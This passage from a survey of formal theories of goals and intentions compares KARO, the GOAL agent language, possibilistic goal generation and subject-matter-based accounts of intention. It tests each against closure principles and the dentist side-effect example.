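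- **LO4, replacement of equivalents.** The filling is a goal and f is equivalent to f∧f, but f∧f is not a goal.
- **LO5, combining.** If the patient also selected p, then f and p would both be goals, but f∧p would not.
- **LO6, weakening to a disjunction.** The counterexample to LO3 is also one to LO6.

Their claim is mistaken for LO1, closure under implication. For an agent to have both φ and φ→ψ as goals, as LO1 supposes, both would have to be false at the current state. But φ→ψ is false only when φ is true, so no agent can have both goals, and LO1 holds trivially. They correctly note in their proof that the selection set may contain φ and φ→ψ without ψ, but a sentence in the selection set is not necessarily a goal.

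The mistake does little harm, because LO1 never gives the agent an unwanted goal. But the mistake suggests that goals about conditionals are a poor test of a definition that requires goals to be unsatisfied.

The same difficulty affects another result from Van Linder and colleagues, that an agent can have φ as a goal and know that φ→ψ without having ψ as a goal. An agent that knows φ to be false also knows that φ→ψ for any ψ, so the result shows little more than that having one goal does not give the agent every other goal. The result resembles the dentist example, but in the proof ψ is a tautology, which fails to be a goal because it is already true, while the patient's pain is not already true.

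She knows that the action of visiting the dentist will result in a filled tooth and pain. The two-state model contains this knowledge, and pain is still not a goal, so the model supports their conclusion better than their own proof does.

LO7 holds because of the second condition. If φ is a goal then φ is false, and if ¬φ is a goal then φ is true, so the two cannot both be goals at the same state. This does not depend on the agent's reasoning ability or on the selection set, which may contain both φ and ¬φ.

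### Leaving out selection

In their restatement of KARO, Meyer and colleagues define a goal as something the agent desires, that is not yet true and that the agent can realise. They explain in a footnote that they leave out selection for simplicity. Under this definition, pain is a goal in the two-state model.

The effect is general. Suppose φ is a goal by the shorter definition, φ entails ψ, and ψ is false now. The agent desires ψ because desire is a normal operator, and ψ is realisable because any sequence of actions that makes φ true also makes ψ true. So ψ is also a goal. The shorter definition leaves out only consequences that already hold, and this exclusion was one of the two ways Cohen and Levesque's agents could avoid being committed to a side effect.

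| Principle | With selection | Without selection |
|---|---|---|
| LO1, closure under implication | Holds trivially | Holds trivially |
| LO2, tautologies as goals | Fails | Fails |
| LO3, closure under valid implication | Fails | Fails only if the consequence is already true |
| LO4, replacement of equivalents | Fails | Holds |
| LO5, combining | Fails | Fails only if the agent cannot achieve both goals together |
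| LO6, weakening to a disjunction | Fails | Fails only if the disjunction is already true |
| LO7, consistency | Holds | Holds |

Selection is therefore doing nearly all the work against side effects. It is the one condition that the framework's later presentation treats as optional.

### What a list of sentences leaves open

The selection set has no closure conditions, so it can include one sentence and leave out another that differs only in form. A patient who selects "the tooth is filled and the patient is home by six" has not thereby selected "the patient is home by six and the tooth is filled". This is odd, given how lenient van Linder and colleagues were about replacing sentences with equivalent ones.

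The order of the two parts does not affect an agent's behaviour. In KARO, an agent can commit to an action that it knows will achieve one of its known goals. An action that makes a conjunction true also makes the reversed conjunction true, so the patient can commit to the same actions whichever version she has selected.

In KARO, the agent decides which parts of a goal to pursue separately, and her choice affects which plans she can commit to. If the patient has selected only the conjunction, she can commit to a plan that gets her tooth filled and gets her home by six. She cannot commit to a plan that achieves only the filling, even when she knows of no plan that achieves both, unless she first selects "the tooth is filled" as a separate sentence. She can do so because she wishes for whatever her wishes entail and can implement whatever her implementable wishes entail.

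KARO also leaves the agent free to select the pain. In the two-state model, the patient has the opportunity and the ability to select p, and if she did, KARO would count pain as one of her goals. KARO is therefore open to the same objection as impossible worlds, that it can describe the patient's goals but doesn't explain them. It is less permissive than impossible worlds, since a goal also has to be wished for, false and implementable. But within those limits the modeller can list any wishes as selected, and only that list distinguishes someone who wants a filling from someone who wants to suffer.

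Van Linder and colleagues reply that wishes are implicit and passive, but this concerns wishes rather than selection. The formal system supports calling wishes passive, since an agent with an empty selection set cannot commit to anything, however many wishes it has. Calling them implicit is harder to defend. The word fits a consequence that the patient has never thought of, but she has thought about the pain, and it would be more natural to say that she does not wish for it.

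### Incompatible goals and satisfied wishes

In KARO, an agent has contradictory wishes only at a state with no wish arrows, where it wishes for everything. At such a state, the first condition excludes nothing, so the agent's goals are all the things it has selected that are false and implementable.

LO7 still holds at such a state, but it does not rule out all contradictory goals. Suppose a patient with an unfilled tooth has selected "the tooth has a gold filling" and "the tooth has a porcelain filling and no gold". Both sentences are false now, and she could achieve either by going to the right dentist, so both are goals. They contradict each other, but neither is the negation of the other, so LO7 does not exclude them. Requiring every state to have at least one wish arrow would exclude them, because all the agent's goals would then be true together at the state the arrow leads to. The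 drawback is that agents could no longer have contradictory wishes.

An agent can also alternate between two goals. For example, a robot might wish for everything, select both "the light is on" and "the light is off" in every state, and be able to press the switch. While the light is off, its goal is to have it on. Once it presses the switch, its goal is to have the light off. Its goals are consistent at each moment, but it would be strange to call the robot rational.

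Even consistent goals may be impossible to achieve together. A patient might want to see the dentist and also catch the last showing of a film at the same hour. Each goal is implementable, but no sequence of actions achieves both. Van Linder and colleagues allow such conflicts. They require only that each goal be implementable individually, and remark that anyone who wants joint implementability can easily add it. Their choice seems reasonable for a list of things an agent would like to achieve, as long as the agent settles any conflict before it acts.

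The requirement that goals be false is more restrictive. Van Linder and colleagues argue that it makes no sense to try to fulfil a wish that is already fulfilled. This is true of fulfilling a wish but not of preserving what one has. A patient with healthy front teeth may brush them twice a day to keep them healthy, yet "the front teeth are healthy" cannot be her goal because it is already true. Under this requirement, someone whose only aim is to keep things as they are has no goals.

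A partial remedy is to combine a condition that already holds with one that does not, since a conjunction is false if any part of it is false. Before the filling, "the tooth is filled and the front teeth are healthy" can therefore be a goal, and it excludes plans that damage the front teeth. A patient who is free from pain cannot have the absence of pain as a goal, but she can have the goal of having her tooth filled and being free from pain if some dentist has anaesthetic. The remedy works only when there is also something to achieve, so it does not help the watchman.

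Meyer and colleagues also use KARO to describe emotions. They adopt a psychological theory by Oatley and Jenkins in which fear arises when something threatens a "maintenance goal". But their definition requires a goal to be unsatisfied, so a state that the agent is still maintaining is not a goal.

### From goals to commitments

An agent in KARO acts on its goals by making commitments, which apply to actions and not to sentences. The first step is a predicate for intention. Can(α, φ) means that the agent knows that it has the ability and the opportunity to perform the action α, and that φ will be true afterwards. Then:

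Intend(α, φ) = Can(α, φ) ∧ K(Goal φ)

Here K means "the agent knows that". An agent therefore intends an action for the sake of an outcome if it knows that the action would achieve the outcome and knows that the outcome is one of its goals.

Van Linder and colleagues based this on a pattern of practical reasoning described by von Wright. In von Wright's version, someone who intends to bring about φ and thinks he must do α to succeed therefore intends to do α. In KARO, α need only be enough to achieve φ, and the agent then has the opportunity to commit to α. This weakening is sensible because a patient with three good dentists in town does not have to commit to visiting all of them.

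In the two-state model, the patient knows that a visit will bring about both the filling and the pain, so Can(visit, f) and Can(visit, p) are both true. Intend(visit, f) is true, but Intend(visit, p) is false because pain is not a goal. This blocks the most important inference in the dentist example, that a patient who intends the filling also intends the pain.

An agent records its commitments, the actions it has promised itself to perform, on an agenda. It has the opportunity to commit to an action if it intends the action for the sake of something in its selection set, and the ability to commit if its agenda is empty. When it commits to a sequence, it adds the first action to its agenda at the current state and the remaining actions to its agenda at the states that follow. An agent always knows its commitments.

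KARO's agenda separates means from side effects, which Rao and Georgeff's goals and the utility-based definitions could not do. Suppose the patient has to phone before the dentist will see her. When she commits to the sequence "phone, then visit", she also commits to phoning, so the phone call is on her agenda. The pain is neither on her agenda nor in her selection set.

This separation works only for means that are actions. Terror Bomber's means, the children's deaths, is an outcome, so it cannot go on an agenda. If he has selected only "the enemy surrenders", KARO treats him like Strategic Bomber and does not count him as intending the deaths. The modeller has to add the deaths to his selection set to represent him correctly, but the logic does not require this.

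Commitments to actions also solve Singh's problem of the patient who has to rinse her mouth twice in a row. In KARO, her goal is the filling, and she can commit to a sequence in which she rinses twice before the dentist fills the tooth. Each rinse leads to a new state, even if it changes none of the facts that the language can describe. Singh's case of the cook who also wants to write a letter remains unsolved, because an agent can make a commitment only when its agenda is empty, so the cook has to settle on a single sequence in advance. Van Linder and colleagues ruled out simultaneous commitments because it was unclear whether the agent should carry them out in parallel or one after another, and in what order. They add that the framework could allow simultaneous commitments.

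An agent always has the opportunity to drop a commitment it has made, but it has the ability to do so only if it no longer intends the action for the sake of anything in its selection set. Van Linder and colleagues call this inability moral, since their agents are loyal. Meyer and colleagues consider the condition an advantage over theories that define persistence by what happens over a possibly infinite future, because a program can check it when necessary. Under this condition, the patient's commitment today also does not depend on what she will learn tomorrow.

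### Goals an agent does not know it has

The 1995 definition required the agent to know that a goal does not hold but is possible. The 1997 definition requires the goal to be false and implementable, so an agent can have a goal without knowing it. For example, the person in front of the safe may have selected "the safe is open" while unsure whether it is already unlocked. If it is locked, opening it is a goal for her, but she does not know that it is.

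The two versions differ less in practice than they appear to, because an agent can commit to an action only for a goal it knows it has. To know this, it must know that the sentence is false and implementable. The definition of intentions restores the condition that the 1997 report removed from the definition of goals. The agent's known goals are therefore the ones to use in predicting what it will do.

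The way selection is defined makes it hard for an agent to know her goals. Selecting φ adds it to her selection set only at the current state. Suppose the patient does not know whether it is raining. She cannot tell a wet state from a dry one, and her selection set is empty at both. It is in fact dry, and she selects the filling. Her selection set at the wet state remains empty, so the filling is not a goal there. Since she could be at the wet state for all she knows, she does not know that the filling is her goal. She therefore cannot intend the visit or commit to it, even though the rain is irrelevant to her dental treatment.

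The same is true of an agent with any uncertainty, unless its selection sets agree at all the states it cannot tell apart. Van Linder and colleagues do not discuss the problem, but they seem to have noticed that agents may not know what they have selected, since one of their results about dropping commitments explicitly assumes that the agent has selected φ if and only if it knows that it has.

Selections are also not guaranteed to carry over to later states. After the patient makes her phone call, she is at a new state, where her selection set may not contain the filling. If that set is empty, she no longer intends the visit for the sake of anything she has selected, and she can drop the rest of her plan. Yet van Linder and colleagues wanted commitments generally to last until the agent had achieved the goals behind them.

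Updating selections the way KARO already updates the agenda would solve both problems. When an agent commits to an action, KARO updates the agenda at every state that the agent cannot distinguish from the current one, and at the states that follow as the agent carries out the plan. If selection worked this way, the framework would also need an action for removing a sentence from the selection set, which it currently lacks. Without one, a patient who changed her mind about the filling would keep it as a goal for as long as she wished for it and could still get it.

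## Goals stored as sentences in agent programs, 2000 to 2016

KARO gives every possible state its own selection set, so an agent that is unsure which state it is in may not know what it has selected. A computer program avoids this problem by storing its goals in a single list of sentences in memory. *Goals in Agent Systems* (van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff, 2008) explains that in languages built around such lists, an agent tries to reach its goals by carrying out plans that are suitable given its beliefs.

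In *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues point out that earlier agent languages, such as AgentSpeak and 3APL, treated goals as sequences of actions, or "goals-to-do". An agent that stores only "phone, then visit" has no record of what the visit is for, so it cannot check whether the visit worked. Their language, GOAL, stores descriptions of the states an agent wants to reach, or "goals-to-be". Van der Hoek and Meyer, who also helped develop KARO, helped design GOAL.

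### The goal operator in GOAL

The mental state of a GOAL agent consists of two sets of sentences, a belief base and a goal base. The belief base must be consistent, and the goal base must meet three conditions:

1. The belief base does not entail any sentence in the goal base.
2. No sentence in the goal base is a contradiction.
3. If a sentence in the goal base entails another sentence, and that sentence meets the first two conditions, then it is in the goal base too.

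Bφ ("the agent believes φ") is true if and only if the belief base entails φ. Gφ is true if and only if φ is in the goal base.

The first condition prevents an agent from having a goal that it already believes to be true. The agent can check this using only its own beliefs, whereas in KARO a goal had to be actually false.

Under the third condition, consequences follow from each goal separately. De Boer and colleagues give the example of an agent whose goals are to be at home and to be at the movies. It does not follow that the agent has the goal of being in both places at once, because it can go to one after the other.

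### The dentist example as a program

Suppose a programmer puts f, "the tooth is filled", in the patient's goal base. The belief base contains f→p, where p is "the patient feels pain". It also contains ¬f and ¬p, since the tooth is not filled yet and the patient feels no pain.

| Sentence | Does f entail it? | Does she believe it? | Is it a goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | Yes | No | Yes |
| p | No | No | No |
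| f∧p | No | No | No |
| f∧f | Yes | No | Yes |
| f∨p | Yes | No | Yes |
| f∨¬f | Yes | Yes | No |

Pain is not a goal because, under the definition, beliefs can only keep sentences out of the goal base, not add them. The patient's belief that fillings hurt, however strong, does not combine with her goal to produce another.

The example is a little too easy, because ¬f already entails f→p. GOAL's sentences have no tenses, so "f→p" describes the present, not her expectation that the filling will hurt. A programmer would record that expectation in the action's description, by specifying that visiting the dentist adds both f and p to the belief base. Pain is still not a goal, since action descriptions do not add goals either.

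The result does depend on where the programmer puts the connection between fillings and pain. De Boer and colleagues say that another system of constraints could replace classical entailment. If the programmer builds "fillings hurt" into that system, f entails p, and pain is a goal until the patient believes she is in pain. Rao and Georgeff's operator had the same weakness.

De Boer and colleagues prove a lemma about which closure principles fail. It covers LO1, LO3, LO4 and LO5 in the table below, and the other rows follow from the definition.

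| Principle | Does it hold in GOAL? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| LO1, closure under implication | No | Neither φ nor φ→ψ entails ψ by itself |
| LO2, tautologies as goals | Never | The agent believes every tautology |
| LO3, closure under valid implication | Unless she already believes the consequence | Third condition |
| LO4, replacement of equivalents | Yes | Equivalent sentences entail each other |
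| LO5, combining | No | Home and the movies |
| LO6, weakening to a disjunction | Unless she already believes the disjunction | Third condition |
| LO7, consistency | No | She may have no opinion on φ, and have both φ and ¬φ as goals |

LO1 held trivially in KARO, but it fails here because an agent may believe neither φ nor φ→ψ and so can have both as goals.

De Boer and colleagues claim that most of the usual problems with such operators do not affect theirs. The claim is fair for believed side effects and conflicting goals, but overstated for logical consequences. The results for LO3 and LO6 are close to those for KARO without selection, and someone who wants to be painted green still has the goal "green or crushed under a steamroller". The disjunction does little harm while the original goal remains, because being crushed would remove the disjunction from the goal base but leave "green"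 in it.

### What a program gains from closure

De Boer and colleagues illustrate the language with an agent that buys books online. Its user wants two, one by Daniel Dennett and one by Bratman, and the goal base starts from a single sentence saying that the agent has bought both. The agent's rules each concern one book. For example, if the agent believes that a book is in the cart, and has the goal of having bought that book, it may pay. The program then works as follows:

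1. The conjunction entails each purchase, so each purchase is a goal and the rules apply.
2. Once the agent believes it has bought the first book, that purchase is no longer a goal. The conjunction remains.
3. Once it believes it has bought the second book, its beliefs together entail the conjunction, so it removes the conjunction as well.

De Boer and colleagues prove that, given suitable initial beliefs, the agent will eventually believe it has bought both books.

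If the program used KARO's selection set instead of the goal base, it would fail at the start, because the set would contain the conjunction but neither purchase on its own, and no rule would apply. If the belief base were also a bare list, the agent would not detect at the end that it had met its goal, because the list would contain the two purchases separately but not their conjunction. A program therefore needs some closure of its beliefs to detect that it has met a goal, and some closure of its goals to work on them in parts.

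For this agent, having the book in the cart is a means and never a goal. It appears only in the conditions of the rules and the effects of actions. GOAL thus leaves it to the programmer to distinguish means from side effects, since the programmer writes a rule for filling the cart but would not write one for causing pain.

### Two faults in the updates

An agent in GOAL gives up a goal when it believes it has achieved it. De Boer and colleagues adopt this policy from Rao and Georgeff's blindly committed agents. The programmer can override the policy with a "drop" action. Dropping φ removes every goal that entails φ.

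This leaves too many goals in place. Suppose the patient decides against treatment and drops f. The sentence f∨p ("the tooth is filled or the patient feels pain") does not entail f, so it stays in the goal base. The disjunction was harmless when it merely followed from her wanting a filling, but now it is a separate goal that pain would satisfy. De Boer and colleagues probably did not intend this, since their rule for proving that a goal survives a drop excludes goals that depend on a dropped one.

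The opposite fault is that some goals don't return when they should. Suppose the patient's goal is "the tooth is filled and the front teeth are healthy". She believes that her front teeth are healthy, so keeping them healthy is not a separate goal. If she chips one, having healthy front teeth should become a goal, and de Boer and colleagues say that it does, comparing the effect to a maintenance goal. But their formula for updating the goal base after an ordinary action only deletes sentences, so the new goal never appears, although the third condition requires it.

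Both faults come from storing the consequences alongside the goals. Van Riemsdijk's *Cognitive Agent Programming* (2006) avoids this by defining φ as a goal if and only if some sentence in the goal base entails φ. The base then contains only what the programmer or the agent has put there, and the program derives the consequences when it needs them. Deleting f therefore removes f∨p as well. For simplicity, van Riemsdijk leaves out the rule that beliefs are not goals, but adding the condition that the agent does not believe φ restores it. Healthy front teeth then become a goal as soon as the agent stops believing she has them.

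### Conflicting goals

Van Riemsdijk's main objection to GOAL's operator is that it never combines goals. Suppose the patient has stored f and h, "home by six", and the program has a plan that achieves both, such as going to a dentist in her street. The rule for using this plan requires f∧h to be a goal. Neither stored sentence entails f∧h, so the rule does not apply, although the plan would achieve everything she wants.

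The remedy is to let goals combine as long as they are consistent:

φ is a goal if and only if some consistent set of sentences from the goal base entails φ.

If the goal base contains f, h and ¬h, then f∧h is a goal, and the agent can pursue ¬h later. A contradiction is never a goal, because no consistent set entails one. This definition handles conflict better than KARO's wishes did.

The definition gives the wrong answer for the man who likes peanut butter and Camembert, but not together. If his goal base lists the two sandwiches, they form a consistent set, so the definition gives him the goal of eating both at once. Adding "not both" as a third goal does not help, because the first two still form a consistent set. The programmer has to write "peanut butter without Camembert" and "Camembert without peanut butter" instead. These contradict each other, so the definition counts each sandwich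 as a goal but not the combination.

Van Riemsdijk proves that when the whole goal base is consistent, the definition amounts to full closure, meaning that the goals are exactly what the base as a whole entails. All seven principles then hold, including LO2, because the definition has no condition on beliefs. Pain is still not a goal in the dentist example, because "fillings hurt" is in the belief base. The chapter containing these results has the same title as a later article, van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Meyer's *Goals in Conflict* (2009).

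Van Riemsdijk also lets goals depend on beliefs and on other goals. For instance, an agent that believes it is at home and has the goal of being in New York should adopt the goal of being at the airport. A programmer can use such rules to make a means into a goal without also writing rules that would make side effects of the trip, such as jet lag, into goals.

Rules for adopting goals can conflict too. Suppose one rule gives a thirsty agent the goal of having coffee unless it has the goal of having tea, and another gives it the goal of having tea unless it has the goal of having coffee. Van Riemsdijk interprets the rules with default logic, a logic for rules of thumb, which produces two sets of goals, one with coffee and one with tea. The agent's goals are always relative to one of these sets, and each set is consistent and closed under logical consequence.

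The agent must then avoid acting on both sets. If it intends to get coffee but is still thirsty, it could switch to the other set and also form an intention to get tea. Van Riemsdijk prevents this by fixing the goals behind existing intentions when computing the sets. This follows Bratman's idea that intentions filter further options.

GOAL has no such filter. Suppose an agent is on a street with its home two stops to the left and a cinema two stops to the right. One rule moves it a stop towards home, and another moves it a stop towards the cinema. GOAL requires only that the agent try each rule again and again, so it may alternate between them forever and reach neither place. Khan and Lespérance argued more generally, in *Logical Foundations for a Rational BDI Agent Programming Language*, that languages with declarative goals ignored an agent's other intentions when selecting a plan, for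 the sake of efficiency. They developed a framework that keeps an agent's chosen goals and plans consistent with each other. The problem was still being worked on in 2016, when *Conflicting Goals in Agent-Oriented Programming* proposed ways of specifying conflicts between goals and handling them while the program runs.

### Ordered alternatives

A list of goals does not tell the agent what to do when it cannot have what it most wants. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2015), in *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal*, therefore store sequences of acceptable outcomes, from best to worst. In their example, Alice would like to visit John on Saturday. Failing that, she would visit her parents, and failing that, she would watch a film at home. They derive four attitudes from such sequences:

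- **Desires** are the acceptable outcomes. They may conflict, unless Alice prefers one sequence to another, in which case the preferred one overrides conflicting items in the other.
- **Goals** are the most preferred desires, one from each sequence.
- **Intentions** are the best outcomes that do not conflict with her beliefs.
- **Social intentions** are the best outcomes that also violate no norm.

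If Alice believes that John is away, she still has the goal of visiting him, but she intends to visit her parents. If John is at home under a court order that forbids visitors, she again intends to visit her parents, but this time it is a social intention. Cohen and Levesque's realism would not allow her goal of visiting John in the first case.

The underlying system is defeasible logic, in which a rule's conclusion stands unless a stronger rule defeats it. Only a basic sentence or its negation can be a goal, so no goal is a tautology, conjunction or disjunction, and most of the seven principles cannot be stated. A sequence can partly replace a disjunction. For example, "a filling, or failing that an extraction" gives the alternatives in the order the agent should try them.

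This simplicity makes the system fast. Governatori and colleagues report that the time needed to compute all these attitudes grows linearly with the size of the set of rules. GOAL, by contrast, has to test whether one sentence entails another, and all known general methods for doing this can take exponential time.

Side effects can still become goals if a belief can convert one goal into another. Governatori and colleagues allow this, so someone who has the goal of going to Madrid, and believes that Madrid is in Spain, may have the goal of going to Spain. This is the principle of believed consequences from the dentist example. If a modeller allows the same conversion for "a filling brings pain", pain becomes a goal. The two beliefs have the same logical form, so the modeller has to decide which of them can convert goals.

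### Degrees of desire

Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi, in *Belief-Goal Relationships in Possibilistic Goal Generation* (2010), claim to avoid both the side-effect problem and the transference problem. They use possibility theory, which gives each world a number between 0 and 1 for how possible the agent considers it. A second number measures how desirable the world is. The degrees for sentences are:

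- **Belief in φ:** 1 minus the possibility of the most possible world where φ is false.
- **Desire for φ:** the desirability of the least desirable world where φ is true.

The proof about side effects uses a patient who wants a tooth filled and believes pain will inevitably follow. Her only desire rule makes every world in which the tooth is filled fully desirable.

| World | Outcome | Possibility | Desirability |
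|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Filling with pain | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Filling without pain | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Pain without a filling | Any | 0 |
| 4 | Neither | Any | 0 |

She believes f→p to degree 1, because it is false only at world 2. She desires the filling to degree 1. Her desire for pain is 0, because pain without a filling is worth nothing to her. As in Konolige and Pollack's theory, pain is not a goal because there is a world where she has pain and no filling.

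The same definition deals with transference, because an agent can be certain of φ without desiring it. Its desire for φ is 0 if φ is true at even one worthless world, so it desires a tautology only if no world is worthless.

So the claim is correct for pain alone. It is less secure for "filled and in pain", which is true only at world 1 and so has a desire degree of 1. On this account, a more specific sentence is always at least as desirable as a less specific one. Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi give the example of a researcher who wants to present a paper at a conference and therefore desires, at least as much, to present it although the organisers have rejected it. They accept such desires as legitimate, even if naive.

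The agent selects its goals from these desires. It finds the sets of desires that it considers most possible and, among those, takes the most desirable. This is a graded version of weak realism, since the agent's goals must all be true together in some world that it considers possible enough. But the filling and the painful filling tie under this definition, because both have possibility 1 and desirability 1. Only the algorithm for computing goals chooses between them, by returning the least specific sentence with the required degree, which here is f.

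That way of breaking ties can produce a goal that is too weak. Suppose the patient wants the filling and wants to be home by six, both to degree 1. Every world where at least one of these is true is then fully desirable, and the least specific sentence that covers them is "filled or home by six". The algorithm returns this disjunction as her only goal, and she can achieve it by not going to the dentist. The problem does not appear in the researcher's case because paying the conference fee is his single strongest desire.

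The algorithm also has to go through every possible world, which is slow. In a later paper, Pereira and Tettamanzi set out to generate goals efficiently from stored formulas for beliefs and desires.

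## Goals limited by subject matter or by an explicit base, 2018 to 2026

In the language GOAL, an agent with the goal of being painted green also has the goal "green or crushed under a steamroller", because its goal base includes what a stored sentence entails. KARO's selection set avoids this, but it can contain a conjunction without either of its parts. A definition between these two would give an agent with the goal "filled and home by six" each part as a goal, without adding disjuncts to any goal. Several philosophers have tried to separate the two kinds of inference by what the sentences are about. The conjunction is partly about being home by six, but the goal of being painted green is not about steamrollers.

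### Topics

The philosopher Francesco Berto used this idea to define operators for attitudes such as knowledge, belief and imagination. Bjerring and Skipper, in *Hyperintensionality and Topicality*, a commentary on his 2022 book, give a truth condition that amounts to this:

Given φ, the agent has the attitude to ψ if and only if (1) ψ is true at every world accessible given φ and (2) the topic of ψ is part of the topic of φ.

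The first half is the usual condition, except that the accessible worlds depend on φ. For the second half, Berto gives rules for how topics combine without saying what a topic is. The words "and", "or" and "not" add no topic of their own, so "f and p" has the same topic as "f or p", formed by merging the topics of f and p.

Bjerring and Skipper do not describe an application to goals, but the condition also applies to them if φ is a goal the agent starts from. Let f again stand for "the tooth is filled" and p for "the patient feels pain". If the agent starts from f, the disjunction f∨p passes the first half of the test but fails the second, because f is not about pain. If the agent starts from "filled and home by six", each part passes both halves.

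Splitting conjunctions restores closure under entailment in minimal models, but not here. Although f is equivalent to f∧(f∨p), only the longer sentence is about pain, so it cannot replace f.

### Decision problems

Beddor and Goldstein, in *A Question-Sensitive Theory of Intention* (2023), apply a similar restriction to intention. They treat an intention as an answer to the question of what to do. The agent's decision problem divides possible worlds into cells that do not overlap, one for each course of action she is deliberating about. The definition is:

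The agent intends φ if and only if φ is true at every world that fits her intentions, and her decision problem covers φ.

In the first version of the theory, a decision problem covers φ if the worlds where φ is true make up one or more whole cells.

Suppose the dental patient is deciding whether to have the filling. Her cells are {1, 2}, where the tooth is filled, and {3, 4}, where it is not. Beddor and Goldstein keep Cohen and Levesque's realism, so her intention worlds must be among her belief worlds. She believes that fillings hurt, so her only intention world is world 1, where the filling is painful. Both f and p are true there. The tooth is filled at every world in the first cell, but pain occurs only at worlds 1 and 3, half of each cell. She therefore intends the filling but not the pain, even though the theory includes the constraint that caused trouble for Cohen and Levesque.

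Beddor and Goldstein handle means with a causal constraint. If a decision problem covers φ, and the agent believes that ψ is a necessary means to φ, then the problem also covers ψ. If a patient believes she has to phone for an appointment, her decision problem must therefore cover the phone call, and by realism she intends it. The constraint also implies that Terror Bomber intends the children's deaths, whereas in KARO the modeller decides whether he does.

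They defend the different treatment of side effects by pointing out that serious consideration takes effort. Thinking about whether to phone makes the patient more likely to get her filling, while thinking about whether to be in pain does not. This reasonably explains the difference, but the worlds alone do not show whether the phoning or the pain is the means, so the modeller has to supply the agent's causal beliefs separately.

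The theory also limits intentions to what the agent thinks she might control. The police may intend to arrest whoever committed a murder without intending that there was a murder. The arrest entails that there was one, but the police would not come to intend this however much they reasoned.

Whether the patient intends the pain depends on which worlds the cells divide. Beddor and Goldstein leave this open but mention the agent's belief worlds as one option. Suppose the patient is also certain that her tooth will not hurt if she leaves it alone. Her belief worlds are then 1 and 4, and among these the filling and the pain both occur only at world 1, so she intends both. Beddor and Goldstein find the same fault in a proposal by the linguist Irene Heim. Under Heim's account, a bomber who believes that civilians will die if and only if the factory is bombed must intend both the bombing and the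 deaths, or neither. Beddor and Goldstein's account avoids this fault only if the decision problem divides some worlds that the agent believes impossible.

### From whole cells to subject matters

In the first version, intending a conjunction does not always imply intending each part. If the patient distinguishes only "filled and home by six" from everything else, neither part makes up a whole cell, so she can intend the conjunction without intending to have her tooth filled.

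Beddor and Goldstein's second version therefore gives every sentence a subject matter. A basic sentence's subject matter is the division of worlds into those where it is true and those where it is false. Negating a sentence leaves its subject matter unchanged, and joining sentences with "and" or "or" combines their subject matters. A decision problem now covers φ if it includes every distinction in φ's subject matter. A problem that covers a conjunction must therefore cover its parts, so splitting is valid. The patient's problem still does not cover the disjunction f∨p, because it does not distinguish painful from painless fillings.

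| Principle | Whole cells | Subject matters |
|---|---|---|
| LO1, closure under implication | No | Yes |
| LO2, tautologies as goals | Yes | Only tautologies that the problem covers |
| LO3, closure under valid implication | No | Only if the problem covers the consequence |
| LO4, replacement of equivalents | Yes | Only if the problem covers both sentences |
| LO5, combining | Yes | Yes |
| LO6, weakening to a disjunction | No | Only if the problem covers the added disjunct |
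| LO7, consistency | Yes | Yes |

The entry for tautologies is awkward because it implies that a patient who is deciding about a filling intends that her tooth be filled or not filled, although that is true whatever anyone does.

Combining is also open to dispute. Goldstein argued in an earlier paper that someone might intend to ski at each of fifteen resorts this winter, yet not intend to ski at all fifteen, because she knows she usually plans too much. Beddor and Goldstein still count combining as a virtue of the theory. They suggest that anyone who disagrees could let intentions come in degrees, require a high enough degree, and keep the condition on subject matter. The man who likes peanut butter and likes Camembert, but not together, is a harder case if the definition is applied to goals.

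### When the patient has thought about the pain

Most dental patients think about the pain beforehand. Beddor and Goldstein discuss a drinker who considers the hangover she will get and drinks anyway. If her decision problem included everything she considers, it would include the hangover, and she would intend to have one. Likewise, the patient who has thought about the pain would intend to feel it.

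Their remedy is to filter what the agent considers before constructing the decision problem, keeping only what she believes will help cause her desires to be satisfied, all things considered. Buying and drinking alcohol pass this test, but the hangover fails because it is merely an effect. Likewise, the patient's phone call and filling pass, but the pain does not.

The filter gives the right answer, but the causal test now separates the filling from the pain, and subject matter only reflects the result. Without the test, a decision problem has the same defect as an awareness set. Beddor and Goldstein present the filter as a proof of concept and accept that another account of the difference between intending and foreseeing could replace it.

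Another difficulty is that a subject matter that covers a sentence also covers its negation. Suppose the patient considers an anaesthetic because avoiding pain would serve her desires. Her problem then covers the absence of pain, so it also covers pain. If she finds the anaesthetic too expensive and goes without, the definition implies that she intends the pain. Beddor and Goldstein could reply that, at that price, avoiding pain no longer serves what she desires all things considered. The reply seems right, but it makes the filter depend on her final decision.

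### Sentences true at the same worlds

Khaitovich and Özgün (2025), in *Hyperintensional Intention*, object that subject matters made from worlds are still too coarse. If two basic sentences are true at exactly the same worlds, they have the same subject matter, so an agent intends both or neither. For example, if every filling produces an ache and nothing else does, an agent who intends to get a filling would also have to intend the ache.

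In one of their examples, a citizen intends to pay her taxes in a country where the monarch always spends tax money on ceremonies. She knows that "her taxes are paid" and "her paid taxes are spent on ceremonies" are true at the same worlds, but she need not intend the second. In another, a clerk intends to sell a ticket for a train with a certain service number. The number determines the platform and departure time, but the clerk is not trying to sell a ticket for that platform or time.

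Their solution treats decision problems as objects without internal structure. A function assigns to each basic sentence the problems that making it true would at least partly solve. An agent intends φ if φ is true at all her intention worlds and is at least a partial solution to her problem. They give a complete set of axioms, including a restricted closure rule under which an agent who intends φ also intends ψ if φ necessarily implies ψ and ψ is also at least a partial solution to her problem.

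The rules for "and", "or" and "not" make a sentence pass the second test exactly when every basic sentence in it passes. In effect, the model assigns each world a list of basic sentences. The patient's list can include the filling and omit the ache, so the filling can be a goal without the ache being one, while a goal of two things together still implies a goal of each.

Khaitovich and Özgün reject awareness sets as a way of modelling intention, but their own list works formally like an awareness set that contains every sentence built from certain basic sentences. The difference is that the modeller should choose the basic sentences by asking what the agent's decision is about and what she controls.

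Control is not always a clear guide to what someone intends. In their dental example, a patient will certainly lose his teeth without treatment, and treatment reduces the chance to 50 per cent. They hold that he intends to save his teeth with a 50 per cent chance but does not intend to lose them with a 50 per cent chance, because he controls only the reduction. But the treatment also makes the chance of loss 50 per cent instead of 100, so he seems to control the remaining chance as much as the reduction.

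The example may show the effect of wording instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares being told of a 40 per cent chance of getting a job with being told of a 60 per cent chance of failing to get it. The two are equivalent, but psychological studies find that people are more inclined to believe in success when they hear the first wording.

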